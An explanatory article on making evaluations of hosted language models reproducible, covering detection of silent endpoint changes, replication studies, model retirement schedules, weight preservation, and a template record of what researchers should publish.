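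If a prompt gave "The" and "A" equally often at first, an unchanged endpoint will still give the same token three times in a row in a quarter of checks, so this result from one prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would do this by chance only about once in a thousand checks (0.25⁵), so if they all do, the model has almost certainly changed. In practice, B3IT measures how far each prompt's token shares have moved and averages this over the five prompts.

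On altered copies of nine open models, B3IT reached a detection accuracy of 0.90, with hourly checks costing the equivalent of $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67. Chauvin and colleagues also tested 131 commercial endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one border input for 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts and for 76% after 2,000. They had chosen mostly inexpensive endpoints, so the results may not hold for the most expensive models.

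They also checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes has a public explanation. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, had announced in its changelog that calls to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would go to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. A researcher who kept sending the old name and didn't read the changelog would have published the new model's results under the old model's name.

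### Models that allow neither method

Some of today's strongest models support neither cheap method. GPT-6 Astra offers neither log-probabilities nor a temperature setting, and Anthropic's newest models run only at temperature 1.0. Hidden reasoning is another obstacle for B3IT, because the model's first token is part of the reasoning, which the customer never sees. B3IT failed for this reason on two endpoints that served OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models through Amazon.

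For these models, the tester has to go back to comparing ordinary replies. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, do this with 800 short requests per check, spread over a fixed set of prompts. They convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and measure the distances between replies. The test statistic is

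2 × average distance between dates − average distance within the first date − average distance within the later date.

If the averages are 0.50 between dates and 0.40 and 0.42 within them, the result is 2 × 0.50 − (0.40 + 0.42) = 0.18. If the endpoint had not changed, the result would be close to zero. A permutation test then gives the p-value, and the system combines the evidence from successive checks and corrects for repeated testing.

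When Leshin and colleagues tested the system on their own servers, it detected a switch to another model, to other serving software or to 8-bit weights at the next check. It took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The researchers also monitored several companies' endpoints for the same open model, Kimi K2. The endpoint of the model's developer, Moonshot, stayed stable in November 2025, while DeepInfra's set off an alarm at nearly every check. When Parasail's endpoint set off an alarm in December, the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

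Two groups who test Kimi K2 through different hosts may get different results from the same weights, so their reports should name the host as well as the model.

### What an alarm means for the score

A detected change may not affect accuracy. The log-probability test can detect one extra training step on one conversation, which is very unlikely to change a benchmark score measurably. One of the 37 suspected changes seems to have been cosmetic, since the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not. None of these tests can distinguish replacing the model from replacing only the hardware.

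A test that detects no change doesn't guarantee that the endpoint is unchanged either. A prompt consisting of the letter "x" is a weak test for a fault that affects only some requests, as Anthropic's routing bug did. A test of the first token would miss a change that made replies shorter without affecting how they begin. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method as a first alarm, followed by a fuller investigation. For an evaluator, that means rerunning benchmark items to see whether the score has changed.

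### A procedure for a small study

The researcher can take most of the useful precautions without a monitoring system.

She first pins the model version by looking up its exact name in the provider's documentation and confirming that it is a snapshot. She also sets the reasoning effort explicitly. If she is using a hosted open model through a service such as OpenRouter, she fixes the host too, so that the service can't send her calls to several companies.

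She then runs all the models within a short period, ideally a day or two. If she tests A in March and B in June, the difference between their scores includes the effect of any change to either endpoint in between. For the same reason, she should rerun an old model, if it is still available, before comparing it with a new one, rather than use its score from last year.

Within that period she interleaves the calls by having the harness put the items in random order and send each one to every model before moving to the next. This helps most when she compares two prompts on the same model, because a fault that lasts an hour will affect both prompts about equally. When she compares models from different providers, a fault may still affect only one of them, but it will affect a random selection of items instead of, say, all the geometry items. If the endpoint changes halfway through, the items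 she ran before the change are still a random subset of the benchmark, so she can report a score for those alone. She can't control the timing with batch processing, so she should at least put both prompts in the same batch.

Before and after the main run, she sends a set of control questions. She might use 20 spare questions and send each one five times on both occasions, for 200 calls in all. At 20 cents a reply this would cost $40, twice as much as the evaluation itself, so she should choose questions with short replies. At 2 cents a reply, it costs $4. She compares each question's accuracy on the two occasions, averages the absolute differences, and runs a permutation test in which she shuffles the ten replies to each question between the two dates. She should do the same with the number of output tokens, including hidden reasoning, because a new default for reasoning effort would probably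 show up in the token counts well before it showed up in the score. Twenty questions are enough to detect a different model or a major fault, but not a change of one or two points in the score.

Finally, the harness logs the date and time of every call and the model name the API returned, which may be more specific than the name she sent. A few weeks later she checks the provider's changelog and incident page for the days of her run, because companies sometimes describe a fault only after fixing it. If a notice covers those days, she uses the log to find which of the 100 answers to collect again.

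## Repeating a published evaluation, and what must be kept for it

To repeat the researcher's evaluation, a second team needs her items, prompts and code, and the model itself. Published studies of commercial models often lack at least one of these. Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat studies from two leading software engineering conferences of 2024, ICSE and ASE, and saw how often this happens.

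One replication team began with 85 papers that ran experiments with language models. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. The team could get only five of the 18 to run. It ran each of the five 30 times, or fewer if the bill reached $500 first. It didn't ask the original authors for help because doing so might have biased the results.

A published number counted as reproduced if it lay within the middle 95% of the rerun results. By that standard, two of the five studies reproduced in part and the other three did not reproduce.

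| Task in the original study | Reruns | Approximate cost | Published numbers that reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating programs into other languages | 15 | $450 | None |
| Summarizing code | 30 | $30 | None |
| Writing regular expressions (search patterns for text) | 30 | $30 | 5 of 26 |
| Finding security flaws in code | 30 | $36 | About two thirds |
| Parsing log files | 30 | $40 | 25 of 32 |

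All the reruns together cost less than $600, so money was not the main obstacle.

The counts in the last column are only a rough guide. Even a perfect copy of the log-parsing study would typically have one or two of its 32 numbers outside the range by chance. If the numbers were independent, all 32 would fall inside it only 19% of the time. A wide range can also make it too easy for a number to pass. In the study of security flaws, one precision score varied between 50% and 82% across the 30 reruns, so the published 75.2% passed, but almost any plausible score would have passed too.

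### The score that fell from 79.9% to about 52%

Run-to-run variation can't explain the gap between the translation study's published result and the reruns. GPT-4 was reported to translate 79.9% of Python programs correctly. In the 15 reruns, the middle 95% of results ranged from 45.6% to 55.3%, and the best run reached 56%.

The paper named the model only as GPT-4, which could mean any of several snapshots. Angermeir and colleagues used `gpt-4-0613` and had to rebuild the software that runs the translated programs and checks their output. The original team may have used a snapshot that was better at this task, or the endpoint may have changed in the meantime. The rebuilt software may also have rejected programs that the original software would have accepted.

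If the paper had given the model's version string, Angermeir and colleagues could have called the same snapshot. With the original translations, they could also have tested the rebuilt software. If 79.9% of those translations still passed, the software would not be the cause of the difference in results.

It is now too late to try the other likely snapshot. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down `gpt-4-0314` on March 26, 2026.

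In the code-summary study, the missing version affected the conclusion as well as the scores. The study proposed adding certain facts about the code to the prompt. When Angermeir and colleagues tried this with `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`, it slightly improved summaries of Java code but worsened those of Python and PHP code. They suspect that their possibly newer version needed different prompts. If so, the original finding was about one version of one model, though readers could easily have taken it as a finding about prompting in general.

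### Ordinary faults and retired models

Most of the failures could have happened in any computational study. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to be usable. Eight didn't name the model, and only 29 gave the temperature. Among the 18 studies that looked complete, six had missing files, six had problems with the versions of the software they relied on, and five had bugs.

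The only cause specific to commercial models was their retirement, which affected five of the 18. Two of those five still ran in part, on models that remained available, and the other three each had at least one other fault. Careless packaging was therefore a bigger problem than retirement at the time of the reruns, about a year after the conferences.

The ACM gives a "reusable" badge to papers whose code and data meet its standards for completeness and documentation, but about half of the papers with this badge no longer met those standards.

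Retirement has since become more important because at least four of the five reruns used `gpt-4-0613` or `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026. According to the tracking site endoflife.date, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo ended that day. Angermeir and colleagues published their code and named their snapshots, but nobody can repeat most of their reruns through OpenAI's standard API.

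### How soon models disappear

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues measured the problem in medical research in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026). They used a language model to find mentions of other models in 61,077 abstracts published between 2022 and March 2026. The 50 most common models had 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, and 77.7% of those mentions were of commercial API models.

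In 41.6% of the mentions, the model's retirement date was no later than two years after the paper's publication. In 2.9%, the model had already been retired when the paper was published. This was true of 57 of the 172 papers that mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The 41.6% figure is already too low because it counts GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which appeared in 1,426 papers, as having no retirement date. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut both down on January 14, 2027, which could raise the share to as much as 58%. Wolfrath and colleagues used a GPT-4o snapshot to read the abstracts, so that step of their own study will also become hard to repeat.

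The study has limits. An abstract that mentions GPT-4 may refer to the chat product, not the API, and the full paper may give a more exact version. Wolfrath and colleagues also left out papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", whose evaluations are probably the hardest to repeat. If a model is retired 18 months after a paper is published, other researchers still have those 18 months to rerun the evaluation.

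Newer models have been retired after less time. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's pages, and each model's lifetime starts from the date in its snapshot name.

| Snapshot | Retirement | Months |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4-0314` | March 26, 2026 | 36 |
| `gpt-4-0613` | October 23, 2026 | 40 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | January 14, 2027 | 29 |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | December 11, 2026 | 16 |
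| `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13` | April 1, 2027 | 17 |
| `claude-3-opus-20240229` | January 5, 2026 | 22 |
| `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` | August 5, 2026 | 12 |
| `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` | January 22, 2027 | 15 |

If a paper takes a year to get from experiment to publication, a model snapshot that stays available for 12 to 17 months leaves other teams little or no time to check the results.

The notice periods are short too. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months for generally available models, but it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on October 14, 2026, only three months ahead. Preview models may get about two weeks. The researcher should look up the retirement date before she starts and do any repeat runs she may need while the model is available.

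An older evaluation harness can fail even while the model is still available. The version of Anthropic's API dated October 21, 2026 returns an error if a call includes a temperature, so a team repeating an evaluation also needs to know which API version the original evaluation used.

### Promises to preserve models

In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" (quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*). The company acknowledges that retiring models takes them away from researchers, and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

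So far, Anthropic has kept one deprecated model available, Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users of the company's chat service can still use the model, and that researchers can apply for API access. Anthropic isn't promising the same for other models, because the cost grows with each one it keeps running.

OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date to some customers who ask its sales team. This is unlikely to suit someone repeating a $20 evaluation. OpenAI does not promise on its deprecations page to preserve model weights.

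If a company preserves a model's weights, outsiders may be able to use the model later, but only if the company runs it again. Even then, the software around the weights may have changed.

A team that finds a Claude model retired can also check Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud service, where some versions follow their own retirement schedules.

### What can still be checked after retirement

Suppose the provider retires model A a year after the researcher's test, and her 100 replies are public. If three of the items turn out to have wrong answer keys, anyone can drop them and recalculate the score. If she had marked two of those three replies correct, the score changes from 80 out of 100 to 78 out of 97, or 80.4%. Someone with a new model can run it on the same 100 items and make a paired comparison with A. Another team can improve the scoring code and apply it to the old replies.

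Nobody can find out how model A would have done with a different prompt or on the 900 items the evaluator left out. If she saved only one reply per item, nobody can measure how much A's answers varied between runs.

Sarkar lost access to four of the eight models in the study within ten weeks, but could still analyze their saved replies without making new calls. The original scores measured only consistency. To see whether the models were also correct, Sarkar later compared the 293 saved outputs with the rules and conditions marked in the prompts. On average, the models found 86% of the marked elements, but about one in five of the elements they presented as copied matched nothing in the prompt.

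A DeepSeek model had failed on all 27 logged attempts, and Sarkar had described DeepSeek's models as inaccessible. The more likely cause of the failures was Sarkar's own code, which ended any call after 60 seconds. Sarkar couldn't confirm this by testing the endpoint with a longer limit, because the provider had since withdrawn the model, and so dropped the claim that DeepSeek's models were inaccessible.

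### Open-weight models as a remedy

Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for work that must stay repeatable, and storing the weights in a permanent archive alongside the paper. A company cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded. The models Sarkar tested were open, so the shutdowns removed only one company's hosted copies.

However, hosted copies of the same weights can behave differently, as the monitoring of Kimi K2 showed, and different evaluation harnesses can give the same model different scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an open model with published MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 because the evaluation code differed.

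Batzner and colleagues also reran three open models on 14 benchmarks from HELM and compared the scores with the official records item by item. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed, a rate consistent with random sampling of tokens. On another benchmark, the official replies from the Pythia models were empty and had scored zero, while the new replies contained text and scored slightly higher.

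The scores on a third benchmark could not be compared because the official run and the rerun used different items. Both runs selected items with the same recipe, but the data-loading software had changed the order of the rows. A list of item identifiers would have exposed the problem immediately.

An archive for an open model should include the weights, the software versions, the numerical precision and the harness. The largest open models need expensive servers, so a small team may still have to pay a hosting company.

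Evaluating an open-weights model also can't replace evaluating a proprietary one. A hospital deciding whether to buy access to a proprietary model needs to know how often that model makes mistakes, and it can't learn this from an open model's results.

An open model is still useful as a reference. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) recommends including one as a baseline. Suppose the researcher also runs her 100 items on archived open weights and gets 71%. A second team later gets 71% from the same weights, but only 60% from the proprietary model that used to get 80%. The items, prompts and scoring code evidently still work, so the drop probably comes from the proprietary endpoint.

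### Why test proprietary models anyway

Results on a model that will disappear are still worth publishing. Many people use these models, and most of the mentions that Wolfrath and colleagues found were of commercial ones. If outsiders stopped testing them, the public would have only the companies' own figures.

A measurement can be worth having even if nobody can repeat it. An election poll records what voters thought in a particular week, and readers judge it by its sample, its questions and its margin of error. An evaluation of a retired model can likewise record how the model performed at the time, if its methods are public.

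Baltes and colleagues likewise consider the evaluation of an opaque product a valid contribution, though the contribution is weaker the less others can inspect the product. They also insist that researchers fully disclose their own instruments. In a paid evaluation, those are the items, the prompt, the harness and the scoring rule, all of which the researcher controls.

Researchers studying a prompting technique have less reason to rely on a proprietary model alone. The reruns of the code-summary study show how badly findings about prompting can generalize, so these researchers should test several models, including at least one with archived weights.

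### A record to publish

The researcher can publish everything a second team needs to repeat the evaluation as a one-page table and a small folder of files. The example below is for model A, and the model name and dates are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Sent and returned: `model-a-2026-09-14`, a snapshot according to the provider's documentation |
| Access | Provider's own API, version 2026-10-21; earliest retirement date September 14, 2027 |
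| Date of run | November 10, 2026, 09:05 to 11:40 UTC |
| Benchmark | Version 1.2, 1,000 items, none excluded; checksum of the file in `README` |
| Subset | 100 items drawn at random without replacement; seed 20261109; identifiers in `items.csv` |
| Prompt | Full text in `prompt.txt`; one wording, fixed before the run; no worked examples, no system prompt |
| Settings | Medium reasoning effort; at most 32,000 output tokens; temperature not adjustable; no tools; one run per item |
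| Code | Harness and scoring rule in `code/`; versions of all packages in `requirements.txt` |
| Raw outputs | `replies.jsonl`: for each call, the item, time, request identifier, full reply, stop reason, token counts and score |
| Failures | 4 refusals, counted as wrong; 2 server errors, resent once; no reply reached the cap |
| Result | 80 of 100 correct; 95% Wilson interval 71.1% to 86.7%; 83.3% if refusals are dropped |
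| Endpoint check | 20 control questions before and after the run; no change detected (p = 0.41) |
| Incident notices | Checked December 1, 2026; none for the day of the run |
| Cost | $20.25 (50,000 input tokens at $5 per million, 800,000 output tokens at $25 per million), plus $4 for the control questions |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If a second team's copy of the benchmark has a different checksum from the original, the two files aren't identical.

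The replies are the most important thing to keep, because nobody can recreate them once the model is retired. They also take up little space. At 3.5 characters per token, 800,000 tokens come to less than 3 megabytes, and even less if some of those tokens are hidden reasoning, which isn't in the saved text. The harness should save each reply as it arrives, before scoring it, so that a bug in the scoring code can't destroy the data.

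Researchers should keep their own copies of the files needed to repeat an evaluation, rather than rely on the provider's website. For example, OpenAI planned to close its Evals dashboard, which stored customers' evaluations, on November 30, 2026, along with a feature that stored reusable prompts.

For an agent, the record also needs the name and version of the scaffold, the definitions of its tools, any instruction files it reads, and the complete log of each run. Without the log, a reader can't tell whether the model made a bad decision or a tool failed.

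### How the record compares with reporting guidelines

The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues, 22 researchers in all, separate what authors must report from what they should report. Authors must report the model's name and version, the date, the settings and all prompts, which the example includes. If the researcher sent her prompts straight to the API, with no processing before or after, she must say so. She should also explain how she arrived at her prompt, which the table leaves out. The guidelines also advise authors to archive the raw outputs.

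Baltes and colleagues describe guidelines from human-computer interaction under which authors need to publish only the prompts central to their claims. That may be reasonable when a language model plays a small part in a larger study, but a benchmark test needs the full text of its prompts.

Medical researchers have a guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, for studies that use language models. Wolfrath and colleagues cite it to support their point that repeating such work depends on the exact model name, version, date of access and prompts. They note that authors still follow reporting checklists inconsistently, and propose that journals require a specific version string and add a separate field for the model version and query date. A required field would probably help more than another checklist, because an editor can see at once if it is empty.

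### A shared format for results

These guidelines are written for human readers. *Every Eval Ever* provides a format that software can also read, with a structured file for each evaluation that records who ran it, the model and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores with their uncertainty. An optional second file holds the prompt, reply and score for every item. A section for additional details can hold anything without its own field, which may include how the researcher drew her subset. Researchers who use one of three common harnesses, including HELM's, can convert their logs automatically.

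By May 2026 the project's public collection held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Averaged over the 31 source formats, only 23% of the results include the temperature and 27% include the platform that ran the model. Because the format accepts incomplete records to accommodate old results, a file can pass the automatic checks without containing enough information to rerun the evaluation.

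Sharing replies can also save money. Hugging Face points out in an article that a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark because none of them can get the others' outputs. It argues that using each expensive run twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined. The article gives no calculation for this claim, and some of the people who wrote it also work on *Every Eval Ever*. The saving applies only to models that someone has already tested, because every new model needs new calls.

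### Obstacles to publishing everything

Publishing items with their answers can spoil a benchmark, because developers train models on text from the internet and a later model may have seen the questions. Replies can leak items too, since models often restate the question before answering. Publishing this material adds little risk if the benchmark is already public. For a private benchmark, the researcher can publish each item's identifier and its score of one or zero, which are enough for paired comparisons and reveal almost nothing about the questions. She can give the full replies to researchers who agree not to post them, or put them in an encrypted archive that web crawlers can't read.

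Copyright may also prevent the researcher from redistributing the benchmark. Angermeir and colleagues had this problem with other people's code, some of which might have no license, so their software downloads each study's files from the original source when someone runs it and applies any corrections openly. The researcher can similarly write a script that downloads the benchmark and selects her 100 items, although it will stop working if the source disappears. She should also attach a license to her own files so that others know they may reuse them.

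The provider's terms may limit what customers can do with replies, for example by forbidding them to train competing models on the text. A researcher should read the terms before publishing and save a dated copy. If the prompts contain personal or confidential material, such as patients' notes, Baltes and colleagues advise removing names and marking the changes, or publishing summaries and examples if that isn't possible.

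Finally, the files need permanent storage. One of the papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined had a badge for available materials, but its repository had expired. An archive such as Zenodo or Figshare is safer than a personal website or a lab's server.
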